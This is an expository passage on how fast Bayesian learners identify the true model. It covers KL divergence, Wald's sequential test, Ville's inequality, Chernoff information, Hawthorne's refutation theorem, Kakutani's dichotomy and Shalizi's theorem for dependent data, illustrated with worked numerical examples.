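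ln(smallest probability of wrongly accepting P) = −n D(P‖Q) + o(n)

where o(n) stands for a term that becomes negligible relative to n.

Like the proof for the posterior, this proof uses the law of large numbers. If P is true, the total log-likelihood ratio of P over Q is very probably close to nD(P‖Q). Suppose the test accepts P whenever the total is at least n(D(P‖Q) − δ), for some small δ > 0. For large n, it rarely rejects a true P. Each accepted sequence is at least exp(n(D(P‖Q) − δ)) times as probable under P as under Q, so the probability that Q produces an accepted sequence is at most exp(−n(D(P‖Q) − δ)). No test can have a better exponent, as *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) also states. A test that nearly always accepts a true P must accept most of the sequences that P typically produces, and Q gives those sequences a total probability of roughly exp(−nD(P‖Q)).

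D(P‖Q) is therefore the exponential rate at which a Bayesian learner's odds for P over Q grow when P is true. It is also the exponential rate at which the probability that Q produces data resembling P's falls as the sample grows.

Suppose an inspector fixes the proportion of faulty machines that the test may miss. The probability of condemning a sound machine then falls at a rate of 0.148 per check, so cutting it by a factor of 1000 takes about 47 more checks. If the inspector instead fixes the proportion of sound machines that the test may condemn, the probability of missing a faulty one falls at a rate of 0.046 per check, and the same cut takes about 149 checks. *Geometric approach to quantum statistical inference* (2020) attributes the asymmetry of the divergence to the difference between the two smallest achievable error probabilities, which persists in the limit of many observations.

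According to *On Stein's lemma in hypotheses testing in general non-asymptotic case* (2023), Stein's lemma suits problems where one type of error is much more serious than the other. If both matter, the relevant exponent is the Chernoff information, which stays the same when the two hypotheses are swapped.

### What evidence costs

Economists need a price for information when they model people who decide how much to find out before acting. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *The Cost of Information*, derive one from assumptions about what a reasonable price would look like. Equally informative experiments cost the same. Two independent experiments cost the sum of their separate costs. An experiment that works with probability one half, and otherwise yields nothing, costs half as much as one that always works. Finally, the cost changes continuously with the experiment, an assumption that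 Liang notes is unnecessary when there are only two states. Only one family of cost functions satisfies all of these:

C = Σ β(i, j) × D(μᵢ‖μⱼ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of states, and μᵢ is the distribution of the experiment's outcomes in state i. The coefficient β(i, j) is the amount C rises for each additional nat of expected evidence for i over j when i is true. Pomatto and colleagues call C the log-likelihood ratio cost. With two states and both coefficients equal to 1, C is the symmetric sum that Kullback and Leibler used. For one check of the machine, C is then 0.148 + 0.046 = 0.194, and for a hundred checks it is a hundred times as large.

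Many economic models instead use mutual information, the expected reduction in the entropy of the learner's beliefs. Pomatto and colleagues compare it with the log-likelihood ratio cost on a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Under mutual information, one flip costs 0.19 units and infinitely many flips cost 0.69, because the learner started with only ln 2 = 0.69 nats of uncertainty. Log odds have no such limit, and the log-likelihood ratio cost grows with every flip. As Pomatto and colleagues divide the two, mutual information seems a better measure of the effort of absorbing available facts, and the log-likelihood ratio cost a better measure of the expense of producing new ones.

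The coefficients can also reflect how hard two states are to tell apart. Suppose the state is US GDP per capita, between $20,000 and $80,000, and β(i, j) falls with the square of the distance between i and j. Then finding out whether the figure is even costs more than 6,000 times as much as finding out, with the same accuracy, whether it is above $50,000. Under mutual information and a uniform prior, both questions cost the same to answer.

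Because β(i, j) and β(j, i) may differ, the cost of evidence can depend on its direction. A 2019 version of the paper applies this to Karl Popper's point that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans proves it. A black swan corresponds to an alarm in the machine example. Suppose that only evidence for "sound" when the machine is sound has a cost, at κ per nat. A check by the alarm monitor then costs 0.046κ. The reverse experiment would be a certificate that a sound machine earns with probability 0.05 and a faulty one with probability 0.001. Each attempt costs 0.148κ, about three times as much, and it would identify a sound machine about three times as fast. In the swan example, Pomatto and colleagues show that the corresponding ratio has no upper limit as the decisive observation becomes rarer. They add that the reverse experiment may be hard to carry out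 at all, because it is not obvious what observation would verify that there are no black swans.

An analyst can estimate these cost coefficients from people's choices. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a person earns v for naming the right one. If the person is right 80% of the time in state 1 and 70% in state 2, Pomatto and colleagues calculate that β(1, 2) is 0.18v and β(2, 1) is 0.03v, so evidence for state 1 costs six times as much as evidence for state 2. If the person is right only 60% of the time in state 2, one coefficient is negative, and no cost function of this kind fits the choices. Choice data can therefore refute the theory, which is a strength.

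An experiment that might rule out a state has infinite divergence in one direction, so its cost would be infinite if the coefficient for that direction is positive. Even one check by a monitor that never gives a false alarm would then have infinite cost, although a learner who uses it still waits an average of 20 checks for a faulty machine's first alarm. Pomatto and colleagues exclude such experiments from their theory and acknowledge that this makes it unsuitable for the many economic models in which information rules states out completely.

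## How many observations are needed and how often the posterior is misled

If model A is true, the average log odds reach the 99% level after about 24 runs of the device. But about one learner in nine sees ten *a*'s in a row at the start and reaches 99% after ten runs, while about one in ten is still below 99% after 43 runs. Some learners favour the wrong model at some point, and a few become almost certain of it.

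### The log odds as a random walk

A random walk is a quantity that changes by an independent random step at each moment. When outcomes are independent and identically distributed, the log odds follow a random walk whose steps are the log-likelihood ratios. If A is true, the steps of +0.470 and −0.916 have an average, or drift, of D(A‖B) = 0.193. The variance of a step, its average squared distance from the drift, is

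σ² = 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.470 + 0.916)² = 0.307

so the standard deviation of one step is 0.555, nearly three times the drift. After n outcomes the average log odds are 0.193n, with a standard deviation of 0.555√n. The standard deviation exceeds the average for the first eight outcomes. After 100 outcomes the average is 19.3 and the standard deviation is 5.5.

Suppose the learner observes until the log odds reach a threshold, and let N be the number of outcomes this takes. Wald's identity connects the average of N with the drift:

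average total change in the log odds = (average of N) × D

The Indian Institute of Science's lecture notes on sequential tests give the two conditions. N must have a finite average, and the decision to stop after k outcomes must depend only on those k outcomes. In the proof, outcome i contributes its step only if the learner has not stopped before it. Whether the learner has stopped by then depends only on the earlier outcomes, which are independent of step i. The average contribution of step i is therefore D times the probability that the learner reaches outcome i, and the sum of these probabilities over all i is the average of N.

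If the walk stops exactly at the threshold, the total change is the log of the target odds minus the log of the prior odds. This gives the time formula

average of N ≈ (ln target odds − ln prior odds) / D(T‖Q)

For A against B, from even odds to 99 to 1, it gives 4.595/0.193, or 23.8 outcomes.

### Overshoot

The walk moves in jumps, so it usually passes the threshold instead of landing on it. The numerator of the formula must include the average size of this excess, called the *overshoot*, or the estimated wait will be too short.

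The exact average wait for the device is easy to find because one *b* cancels nearly two *a*'s. In all but the longest runs, the learner first reaches 99% when the number of *a*'s exceeds twice the number of *b*'s by 10. That difference rises by 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 per outcome on average, and it can't jump past 10 because it rises by at most one at a time. The average wait is therefore 10/0.4 = 25 outcomes. In the longest runs the required difference is slightly smaller, which brings the exact average to 24.9. The overshoot averages 0.2 nats.

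Overshoot is larger when the steps towards the threshold are larger. If B is true, the learner reaches 99% on a *b*, which moves the log odds by 0.916 nats. The average overshoot is 0.49 nats, so the average wait is 22.8 outcomes, compared with 20.6 from the formula. For the faulty machine, a single alarm adds 3.9 nats, and the true average is about 44 checks, compared with 31 from the formula.

### How much the wait varies

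A second identity of Wald's gives the spread. The difference between the total change and N × D has an average square of σ² times the average of N. If the overshoot is small, the total change is a fixed number h, the distance to the threshold, so the only random part of the difference is N × D. Its variance is D² times the variance of N, which leads to

variance of N ≈ hσ² / D³

The spread therefore depends on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio as well as on the divergence. For A against B, the formula gives a variance of about 197, or a standard deviation of about 14, compared with the exact standard deviation of 14.6.

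| True model | Rival | Drift | Variance of one step | Average wait to 99%, by formula | Standard deviation, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.193 | 0.307 | 24 | 14 |
| B | A | 0.223 | 0.480 | 21 | 14 |
| A | C | 0.0070 | 0.0132 | 656 | 421 |
| Faulty | Sound | 0.148 | 0.746 | 31 | 33 |

Learning is faster on average if B is true than if A is, but the number of observations needed is just as variable because the steps vary more. For the faulty machine, the standard deviation exceeds the average.

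When two models are close together, the variance of a step is about twice the divergence, so the standard deviation of the wait is about √(2/h) times its average. At h = 4.595 this is 66%, and more precise measurements do not change it. Only a more distant threshold reduces the relative spread. For example, a learner who starts at 1000 to 1 against A needs 60 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of 22.

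About half of the learners for whom A is true fall below 99% again at least once after reaching it. A *b* on the next run is enough to cause this, because it subtracts 0.916 from the log odds, which first pass the 99% threshold by at most 0.470.

### Stopping at either of two thresholds

A learner who doesn't know which of two models is true can stop when either model's posterior probability reaches 99%. This is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) describes it as a running log-likelihood ratio with an upper limit for accepting one hypothesis and a lower limit for accepting the other. To hold the two error probabilities at α and β, Wald's approximation sets the upper limit on the likelihood ratio at (1 − β)/α. If both are 1%, the limit is 0.99/0.01 = 99.

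Stopping early greatly reduces the average number of runs needed. An experimenter who always takes 50 runs and then picks the more probable model is wrong 1.4% of the time if A is true and 0.8% of the time if B is. The sequential test has an error probability below 1% in both cases, and it takes about 25 runs on average if A is true and 23 if B is. The average is lower because the test stops after few runs when the results happen to be clear and continues only when they are not.

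### How far a false model can get ahead

When A is true, half of the learners who start at even odds consider B more probable at some point. A single *b* on the first run is enough. But a false model rarely gets far ahead. The probability that the evidence ever multiplies the odds for a false model over the true one by k or more is at most 1/k.

To see why, let T be the true model, Q a false one, and

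Rₙ = [Q(x₁) × … × Q(xₙ)] / [T(x₁) × … × T(xₙ)]

This is the factor by which n outcomes have multiplied the odds for Q over T. Turing's observation that the factor for a false hypothesis averages 1 applies to each new outcome separately. Whatever the first n outcomes were, the average of the next value is

Rₙ × Σ T(x) × Q(x)/T(x) = Rₙ

or less, if Q gives some probability to outcomes that T rules out. A process whose next value always averages its present value is a *martingale*, and if the average can also be lower it is a *supermartingale*.

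Suppose the learner stops when R reaches k or after n outcomes, whichever comes first. Stopping cannot raise the average of a supermartingale, so the average of R at the stopping point is at most 1. R is at least k in every run that reached k, and it is not negative in the others. Therefore k times the probability of reaching k within n outcomes is at most 1. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching k is at most 1/k.

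The result is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939. Ville thought of R as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against T at the odds that T implies. If T is true, the gambler has only a small probability of getting rich with any betting strategy. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the average of R at the stopping point is at most 1 for any stopping rule because R can never be negative.

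Ville's inequality therefore also limits a dishonest experimenter. Suppose A is true, and someone who wants to promote B plans to collect data until the evidence favours B by 99 to 1 and publish only then. The probability of success is at most 1/99, even with unlimited time.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the bound as the starting value of the process divided by the threshold. The prior odds set the starting value, so a learner who begins with odds of 1 to 10 for the false model has at most a 1/990 chance of ever reaching 99 to 1 for it. The same argument covers several rivals at once, because a sum of martingales is a martingale. One divided by the posterior of the true model equals 1 plus the rivals' total odds against it, so the average of this quantity never rises. The probability that the true model's posterior ever falls to 1/k of its prior is therefore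 at most 1/k, no matter how many rivals there are. With equal priors on A, B and C, a learner has at most a 1% chance of ever giving the true one a probability of 1/300 or less.

The guarantee requires that one of the candidates is true, and it fails if the outcomes come from some other distribution.

### Why the real chance is lower than the bound

Ville's inequality is an equality only if the process lands exactly on the threshold, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out. Otherwise

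probability of ever reaching k = (1/k) × average of exp(−overshoot)

where the average is over runs in which Q is true. For the device, the bound on ever reaching 99 to 1 for B when A is true is 1.01%, and the actual probability is about 0.63%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that a test designed to mislead at most 5% of the time may mislead only 3.2% of the time. A researcher with a fixed maximum number of observations can use this slack, by calculating the probability exactly and choosing a lower threshold that still keeps the error within 5%.

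### The typical posterior and the average posterior

Ville's inequality bounds the chance that the posterior is ever misled during learning. The chance that it is misled after a particular number of outcomes falls exponentially as that number grows, but more slowly than the divergence would suggest.

The next table assumes even prior odds. The second column shows the posterior probability of B when exactly four in five outcomes are *a*, the typical proportion if A is true. The third shows the average posterior probability of B over all runs. The last two show the probability that the learner favours the wrong model.

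| Outcomes | Typical posterior of B, if A is true | Average posterior of B, if A is true | Probability of favouring B, if A is true | Probability of favouring A, if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.7% | 21.5% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| 25 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 1 in 235 million | 0.089% | 0.074% | 0.044% |

After 100 outcomes, the average posterior of B is about 200,000 times the typical one because of a few unlucky runs. Only 0.6% of runs have fewer than 70 *a*'s, but they contribute about 96% of the average. The typical posterior falls at the KL rate, 0.193 per outcome. The average posterior and the probability of favouring the wrong model fall more slowly, at a rate of about 0.053 per outcome, the *Chernoff information* between A and B.

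### Deriving the Chernoff information

A learner who starts at even odds favours B whenever the proportion of *a*'s is below 66.1%, the point at which the evidence is exactly balanced. If A is true, a sequence with such a low proportion is a rare event. The probability that a model produces outcomes with given frequencies is roughly exp(−n × D(frequencies‖model)), so the most probable way to be misled is the one closest to A, which is the balance point itself:

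D((0.661, 0.339)‖A) = 0.0528

If B is true, the learner is misled when the proportion is above 66.1%, and the most probable way is again the balance point:

D((0.661, 0.339)‖B) = 0.0528

The two values are equal because the log-likelihood ratio between A and B averages zero at the balance point. The Chernoff information therefore does not depend on which model is true, unlike the KL divergence.

The general formula for two distributions P and Q is

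C(P, Q) = −min ln Σ P(x)^s Q(x)^(1−s)

with the minimum over s between 0 and 1. It follows from an argument like the one for Ville's inequality. Suppose P is true. The learner favours Q, or is undecided, when Rₙ, the factor for Q over P, is at least 1. In those runs Rₙ raised to the power 1 − s is also at least 1, so their probability is at most the average of that power. Since the outcomes are independent, this average is the sum in the formula raised to the power n. Choosing the best s gives

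probability of favouring Q when P is true ≤ exp(−n × C(P, Q))

For A and B the sum is ½(1.6^s + 0.4^s). Its minimum is 0.9486, at s = 0.482, so the exponent is −ln 0.9486 = 0.0528. This exponent is the best possible, but the bound is too high by a factor that grows roughly like √n. After 100 outcomes the bound is 0.5%, while the actual values are 0.074% and 0.044%.

The average posterior follows the same rate. At even prior odds, the average posterior of B when A is true is the sum of

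A(x) × B(x) / [A(x) + B(x)]

over all sequences x of n outcomes. The expression stays the same if A and B change places, so the average posterior of the wrong model is identical whichever is true. Each term also lies between half of the smaller of A(x) and B(x) and the whole of it. The smaller probabilities, summed over all sequences, equal the sum of the two probabilities of favouring the wrong model. The average posterior must therefore fall at the same exponential rate as those probabilities.

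Alfréd Rényi studied this question in the 1960s for any finite number of candidates. According to Csiszár, Rényi proved that the probability of choosing the wrong candidate falls exponentially, and that the learner's remaining uncertainty, measured by entropy, falls with the same exponent. For two candidates, Rényi found an exact asymptotic formula for the error probability, which Igor Vajda extended to any finite number. Rényi also used Hellinger integrals, which are the sums above with s = ½, to bound the remaining uncertainty for observations that are independent but not identically distributed. For A and B, s = ½ gives an exponent of 0.0527, almost as good as the best one.

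### Which rate answers which question

The KL divergence describes how sure a learner is likely to be after n outcomes, and how long it usually takes to reach a given certainty. The Chernoff information describes how many of a large group of learners will favour the wrong model after n outcomes, and how large a fixed sample must be to make that error improbable. For the device, cutting the typical odds of B by a factor of 1000 takes 36 more outcomes, while cutting the probability of favouring the wrong model by the same factor takes up to 131 more.

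The Chernoff information is always smaller than either divergence. When two models are close, it is about a quarter of their divergence, so for A and C it is about 0.0018. For the alarm it is 0.021, far below the rate of 0.148 at which the odds typically grow when the machine is faulty. The gap is this large because a faulty machine can stay quiet for a long time by chance.

With several rivals, the probability that some rival has a higher posterior than the true model eventually falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the smallest Chernoff information between the true model and any rival. The rival with the smallest Chernoff information need not have the smallest KL divergence, so the model that takes longest to rule out in a typical run may differ from the one that causes the most errors.

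### Hawthorne's Probabilistic Refutation Theorem

Philosophers have wanted a guarantee that covers any sequence of experiments, not only repetitions of the same one. Hawthorne's *Probabilistic Refutation Theorem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bounds the probability that a false hypothesis fits the data poorly compared with a true one after n independent observations. It complements the Falsification Theorem, which covers outcomes that the false hypothesis rules out.

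Hawthorne calls the KL divergence of the true hypothesis from the false one, in bits, the "expected quality of information". Let Ē be its average over the n observations. Let γ be a number below 1/e², or about 0.135, such that no outcome possible under the true hypothesis T has a ratio Q(x)/T(x) below γ. For any positive ε < 1 with Ē > −(log₂ ε)/n, the theorem states that, if T is true,

P(likelihood ratio of Q over T < ε) > 1 − (1/n) × (log₂ γ)² / (Ē + (log₂ ε)/n)²

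The observations can be of entirely different kinds, the priors play no part, and the bound applies at a finite n.

Suppose A is true and Q is B. The divergence is 0.278 bits. The ratio B(x)/A(x) is 0.625 for an *a* and 2.5 for a *b*, so any γ below 0.135 is allowed, and γ = 1/8 makes (log₂ γ)² equal to 9. Take ε = 1/100, which means that the evidence favours A by more than 100 to 1. After 100 outcomes the bound is

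1 − (1/100) × 9 / (0.278 − 0.066)² = −1.01

which says nothing, since every probability is at least zero. The bound first becomes positive at 161 outcomes. After 1000 it is 0.88.

The actual probability is far higher. After 100 outcomes, the likelihood ratio for B is below 1/100 if at least 70 of them are *a*'s, which has a binomial probability of 99.4%. The probability that the ratio is below 1/100 is already 95.7% after 60 outcomes, while the theorem guarantees 95% only after about 2,400.

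### Why the bound is loose

Hawthorne's proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average, given its variance. The resulting bound is looser than it needs to be for two reasons. The first is that it uses (log₂ γ)² in place of the actual variance of the log-likelihood ratio, in bits squared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* gives a sharper version of the theorem that uses the variance itself. For A against B the variance is 0.64, about a fourteenth of the 9 that (log₂ γ)² gives. The condition on γ is there only to ensure that (log₂ γ)² is at least as large as the variance. A γ of 0.625 would fit every outcome but would give 0.46, which is too small because it doesn't account for the larger step towards B when a *b* is observed.

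The theorem in Hawthorne's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* allows γ up to 1/3, which gives a better bound for the same data. The table compares the versions for ε = 1/100.

| Method | After 100 outcomes | After 1000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with γ = 1/8 | no information | 0.88 |
| Theorem with γ = 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Version with the actual variance | 0.86 | 0.991 |
| Actual probability | 0.994 | above 1 − 10⁻²¹ |

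The second source of slack is Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance and so must also hold for distributions with much heavier tails than a sum of many independent steps has. Its bound on the probability of failure shrinks like 1/n, while the actual probability shrinks exponentially, at the rate of the Chernoff information. Even with the exact variance, the bound after 1000 outcomes is still about 1 in 115.

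Hawthorne acknowledges the gap and illustrates it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* with a bent coin whose probability of heads is 2/3 under the true hypothesis and 1/3 under the rival. The note's lower bound on the probability of a likelihood ratio below 1/16 is 0.70 after 52 tosses and 0.95 after 204, while the actual probabilities are above 0.975 and 0.999999. These bounds use γ = 1/2, which the theorem does not allow. With γ = 1/8, the theorem gives no information after 52 tosses and a bound of only 0.55 after 204. The note's bounds are still valid because they follow from the sharper version, since the variance of the log-likelihood ratio for this coin is 0.89, below the value of 1 that γ = 1/2 supplies.

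For any particular pair of hypotheses, the exact probability is a better guide than the theorem, as Hawthorne also says. The theorem is useful before anyone has specified the hypotheses or the experiments. It shows that a true hypothesis will very probably beat a distinct rival after enough observations, provided the average divergence does not shrink towards zero as the observations accumulate.

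## Evidence that changes over time or depends on the past

Hawthorne's theorem allows observations of different kinds, but it guarantees identification only if the average divergence does not shrink towards zero. Evidence can fade, though. Two theories of how a disturbance dies away may disagree sharply about the first few readings and predict almost the same values afterwards. Outcomes can also depend on earlier outcomes, as one day's weather depends on the day before. (They may even depend on what the learner chooses to observe, which is a separate problem.)

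### Independent observations that differ

Suppose first that the observations are independent but that each has its own distribution. On observation k, the true model gives the distribution T_k and a rival gives Q_k. The log odds are still a sum of log-likelihood ratios, so their average change after n observations is the total divergence

S_n = D(T₁‖Q₁) + … + D(T_n‖Q_n)

*Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations* (Ghosal and van der Vaart, 2007) replaces the single divergence for identical repeats with the average S_n/n. If this average converges to a positive value, the analysis changes little. For example, if every other run uses a device on which models A and B agree, the drift falls from 0.193 to 0.096 per run, and the average number of runs needed to reach 99% posterior probability doubles.

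The harder cases are those in which S_n/n goes to zero. Suppose that a coin is fair, and consider two rivals, one at a time. One gives heads a probability of 0.5 + 0.4/k on toss k, which is 90% on the first toss, 70% on the second and 54% on the tenth. The other gives 0.5 + 0.4/√k, which is 90%, 78% and 63% on the same tosses. When a rival's probability of heads is 0.5 + δ, the divergence of the fair coin from it is

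−½ ln(1 − 4δ²)

or about 2δ² when δ is small. The divergence on toss k is therefore about 0.32/k² for the 1/k rival and 0.32/k for the 1/√k rival. The sum of 1/k² over all k is finite, and the total divergence from the 1/k rival never exceeds 0.726. The sum of 1/k grows like ln n, so the total divergence from the 1/√k rival is about 0.32 ln n + 0.45, which has no upper limit.

| Tosses | Average log odds against the 1/k rival | Probability of the fair coin | Average log odds against the 1/√k rival | Probability of the fair coin |
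|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 66.7% | 1.20 | 76.8% |
| 100 | 0.72 | 67.3% | 1.93 | 87.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 67.4% | 3.40 | 96.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 67.4% | 4.87 | 99.2% |

The probabilities are those of a learner who started at even odds and whose log odds equal the average.

Against the 1/k rival, the average log odds level off at a value equivalent to odds of about 2 to 1 for the fair coin. The first ten tosses supply 96% of the total expected evidence, and the first toss alone supplies 70%. The final odds therefore depend heavily on chance in the earliest tosses. If the first toss is tails, the average log odds end at the equivalent of 6.2 to 1 for the fair coin. If it is heads, they end at about 1.5 to 1 for the rival. Roughly a third of learners favour the wrong model permanently, though few favour it strongly.

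Against the 1/√k rival, the average log odds reach the 90% level after only 233 tosses but the 99% level after about 419,000, because each tenfold increase in the odds multiplies the required number of tosses by about 1,300. Even after 419,000 tosses, the standard deviation of the log odds is about 3.1, so about one learner in fifteen still considers the biased coin more probable. The posterior probability of the fair coin does converge to 1, but the rival's odds fall roughly as n^(−0.32) rather than exponentially. This convergence happens even though Hawthorne's bound gives no information here at any n, so the bound's condition is sufficient for identification but not necessary.

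### Kakutani's dichotomy

The two rivals illustrate a theorem that the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948. It applies to two models under which the observations are independent and neither of which rules out an outcome that the other allows. Either someone who saw the entire endless sequence would know for certain which model had produced it, or they would still be uncertain. The theorem excludes intermediate cases, such as two models that someone who saw the full sequence could tell apart only half of the time.

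Gubinelli (2021), in *Stochastic Processes*, a set of lecture notes, proves the result from R_n, the factor for the rival over the truth in Ville's inequality, which averages 1 when T is true. The trick is to take square roots. On observation k, the average square root of the new factor is

a_k = Σ √(T_k(x) Q_k(x))

which is 1 if the two distributions are the same and less than 1 otherwise. Dividing √R_n by the product a₁ × … × a_n gives a martingale. It is never negative, so it converges to a finite limit. If the product of the a's shrinks to zero, √R_n must shrink to zero too, and the learner identifies the truth. If the product stays above zero, R_n settles at a random value that still averages 1, and the rival keeps some of its probability for ever. For the 1/k rival the product settles at about 0.85. For the 1/√k rival it falls to zero, roughly like n^(−0.08).

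*Infinite random graphs* (2026) includes a simpler test for coin tosses and other two-outcome observations whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. It depends on whether the squared differences between the two models' probabilities have a finite sum, which happens exactly when the total divergence is finite. Gubinelli sets an exercise with a rival whose probability of heads on toss k is ½ + ½k^(−α). If α is at most ½, the learner identifies a fair coin. If α is larger, tails on the first toss rules out the rival, which gives heads probability 1 on that toss, but after heads no number of further tosses can settle the question. A similar test applies to measurements. *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals. Part II* (2021) quotes a 1965 theorem of Shepp for a rival that shifts reading k by h_k. Under a regularity condition on the errors, the full sequence of readings identifies the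 true model if and only if the squares of the shifts have an infinite sum.

If the total divergence is finite, the learner never becomes certain, but an infinite total does not guarantee that the learner will. Suppose that, in the alarm example, a sound machine never gives an alarm and a faulty one gives an alarm on check k with probability 0.05/k². Every check has infinite divergence when the machine is faulty, yet only 8% of faulty machines ever give an alarm. For the other 92%, a learner who starts at even odds ends at 1.09 to 1 in favour of "sound". The divergence is infinite because of an alarm that will probably never happen. An infinite total does guarantee certainty if the log-likelihood ratios stay within fixed limits, as they do for the two coins.

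### Outcomes that depend on earlier ones

When outcomes are dependent, each model gives probabilities for the next outcome in the light of the earlier ones. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the log odds are again a sum with one term per outcome. The *divergence rate* of the true model T from a rival Q is the long-run average of these terms:

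h(Q) = lim (1/n) × average of ln[T(x₁, …, x_n) / Q(x₁, …, x_n)]

It replaces D(T‖Q) in the formulas for identical repeats, and equals it when the outcomes really are independent and identically distributed.

Consider a process that produces *a* or *b* and switches from one to the other with probability 0.7 at each step. In the long run it gives equal numbers of each, just like a fair coin, and a learner who only counted the *a*'s and compared the proportion with one half would notice nothing. But each switch adds ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 to the log odds for the switching model over the coin, and each repeat subtracts 0.511. The rate is

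0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082

so about 56 steps take the average log odds from zero to the 99% level. The order of the outcomes now matters. The sequence *ababab​baba* favours the switching model by 8.9 to 1, while *aaaaabbbbb*, which has the same five *a*'s and five *b*'s, favours the coin by about 43 to 1.

The switching process is a *Markov chain*, in which the next outcome depends only on the current one. In Ghosal and van der Vaart's general formula for a chain that starts from its long-run distribution, the total divergence is n times an average divergence per step, plus a fixed amount for the first outcome. The average weights the divergence after each outcome by how often the true chain produces that outcome.

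This weighting can reverse which true model the learner identifies faster. Suppose two chains both move from *a* to *b* with probability 0.05, but after a *b* one repeats it with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5. They differ only after a *b*, and there they differ exactly as models A and B do. If the 0.8 chain is true, a fifth of the outcomes are *b*'s, and the rate is 0.2 × 0.193 = 0.039. If the 0.5 chain is true, one outcome in eleven is a *b*, and the rate is 0.223/11 = 0.020. The learner needs about 119 steps when the 0.8 chain is true and 227 when the 0.5 chain is true, even though an observation made after a *b* provides more evidence on average in the second case.

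Chains with a longer memory also have a rate. Rached, Alajaji and Campbell (2003), in *A Formula for the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Rate Between Discrete Markov Sources*, derive a computable expression for chains with finitely many outcomes, any fixed length of memory and any starting distribution. The rate need not exist for other processes. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (2013) lists, among the cases where it does exist, a stationary process (one whose probabilities do not change over time) compared with a Markov chain. *Ziv-Merhav estimation for hidden-Markov processes* (2024) notes that the rate can fail to exist even for two *ergodic* processes, which are processes where the frequencies in any single long run match the overall probabilities.

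### Shalizi's theorem

The learner also needs the log odds in a single run to follow their average. For identical repeats, the law of large numbers ensures this. For dependent data, statistician Cosma Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* instead uses the *asymptotic equipartition property*, also known as the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman theorem. In its basic form, the property is that the probability a stationary ergodic process gives to its own long sequences shrinks exponentially at a steady rate, called the entropy rate. The switching process gives a typical sequence of n outcomes a probability of about exp(−0.611n), while the fair coin gives every such sequence exp(−0.693n). The difference between 0.693 and 0.611 is the divergence rate, 0.082.

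Algoet and Cover prove the property by bounding the rate for a single run between two others. One comes from approximating the process by chains with longer and longer memories, and the other from predicting each outcome from the infinite past. The two bounds agree in the limit. *The Strong Ergodic Theorem for Densities* (Barron, 1985) extends the result to continuous measurements and to likelihood ratios against a Markov model, the form a learner needs to compare models.

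Shalizi makes seven assumptions. The first is a technical one about measurability. The next two are that every candidate θ has a divergence rate h(θ) from the truth, and that in almost every run the log-likelihood ratio per step converges to it. The fourth is that the prior does not put all its weight on candidates with infinite rates. The last three limit the prior weight of candidates whose likelihoods are slow to reach their long-run behaviour. The first six lead to

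(1/n) ln(posterior of θ) → min h − h(θ)

where min h is the smallest rate among the candidates. With the seventh, the posterior probability of any set of candidates goes to zero if their rates all stay above min h by some margin.

Shalizi found the theorem through an analogy with evolution. Bayes' rule has the same form as the replicator equation, a model of natural selection in which each type's share of a population grows in proportion to its fitness. Candidates correspond to types, posterior probabilities to population shares, and likelihoods to fitness. If a type's long-run fitness is below that of the best type, its share declines exponentially at a rate equal to the difference.

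For a finite list, the last three assumptions hold automatically, because if each log-likelihood ratio converges, all of them are close to their limits after some point. If the truth is on the list, min h is zero, and the posterior probability of a false candidate falls like exp(−n h(θ)). This is the result for identical repeats, with the divergence rate in place of the divergence. The formula with min h also covers lists that do not contain the truth, where min h can be positive.

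An infinite list needs the extra assumptions because it can contain models that merely memorise the data. In *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009), a blog post about the paper, Shalizi recalls that he first had a proof that Bayesian updating always works. The proof had to be wrong, and its mistake was to assume that all candidates are equally well behaved. A model that has memorised the first 13,127 observations and predicts that they will repeat forever fits perfectly until observation 13,128 or soon after. By the time it fails, another model has memorised twice as many. A finite list can contain only finitely many such models, and all of them eventually fail.

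The theorem also applies to outcomes that depend on an unlimited past. Shalizi's example is the even process, a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s come in blocks of even length. A 0 can come next only if the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, and that 0 can be arbitrarily far back, so no Markov chain with a fixed memory reproduces the process exactly. The even process has an entropy rate of 2/3 of a bit per outcome and a fair coin has 1 bit, so the divergence rate is 1/3 of a bit, or 0.231 nats. About 20 outcomes are therefore enough to identify the even process when the alternative is the coin. If the coin is the true model, the first odd block of 1s between two 0s rules out the even process.

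### When there is no single rate

Ville's inequality holds for dependent outcomes too, because the average factor in favour of a false model is at most 1 whatever the past outcomes were. So if the true model is among the candidates, a learner is unlikely ever to become nearly certain of a false one. But the learner may not approach the truth at a steady exponential rate.

The two fading coins both have a divergence rate of zero, so Shalizi's theorem shows only that the rival's posterior does not fall exponentially in either case. Unlike Shalizi's theorem, Kakutani's theorem can distinguish the rival that the learner eventually rejects from the one that survives.

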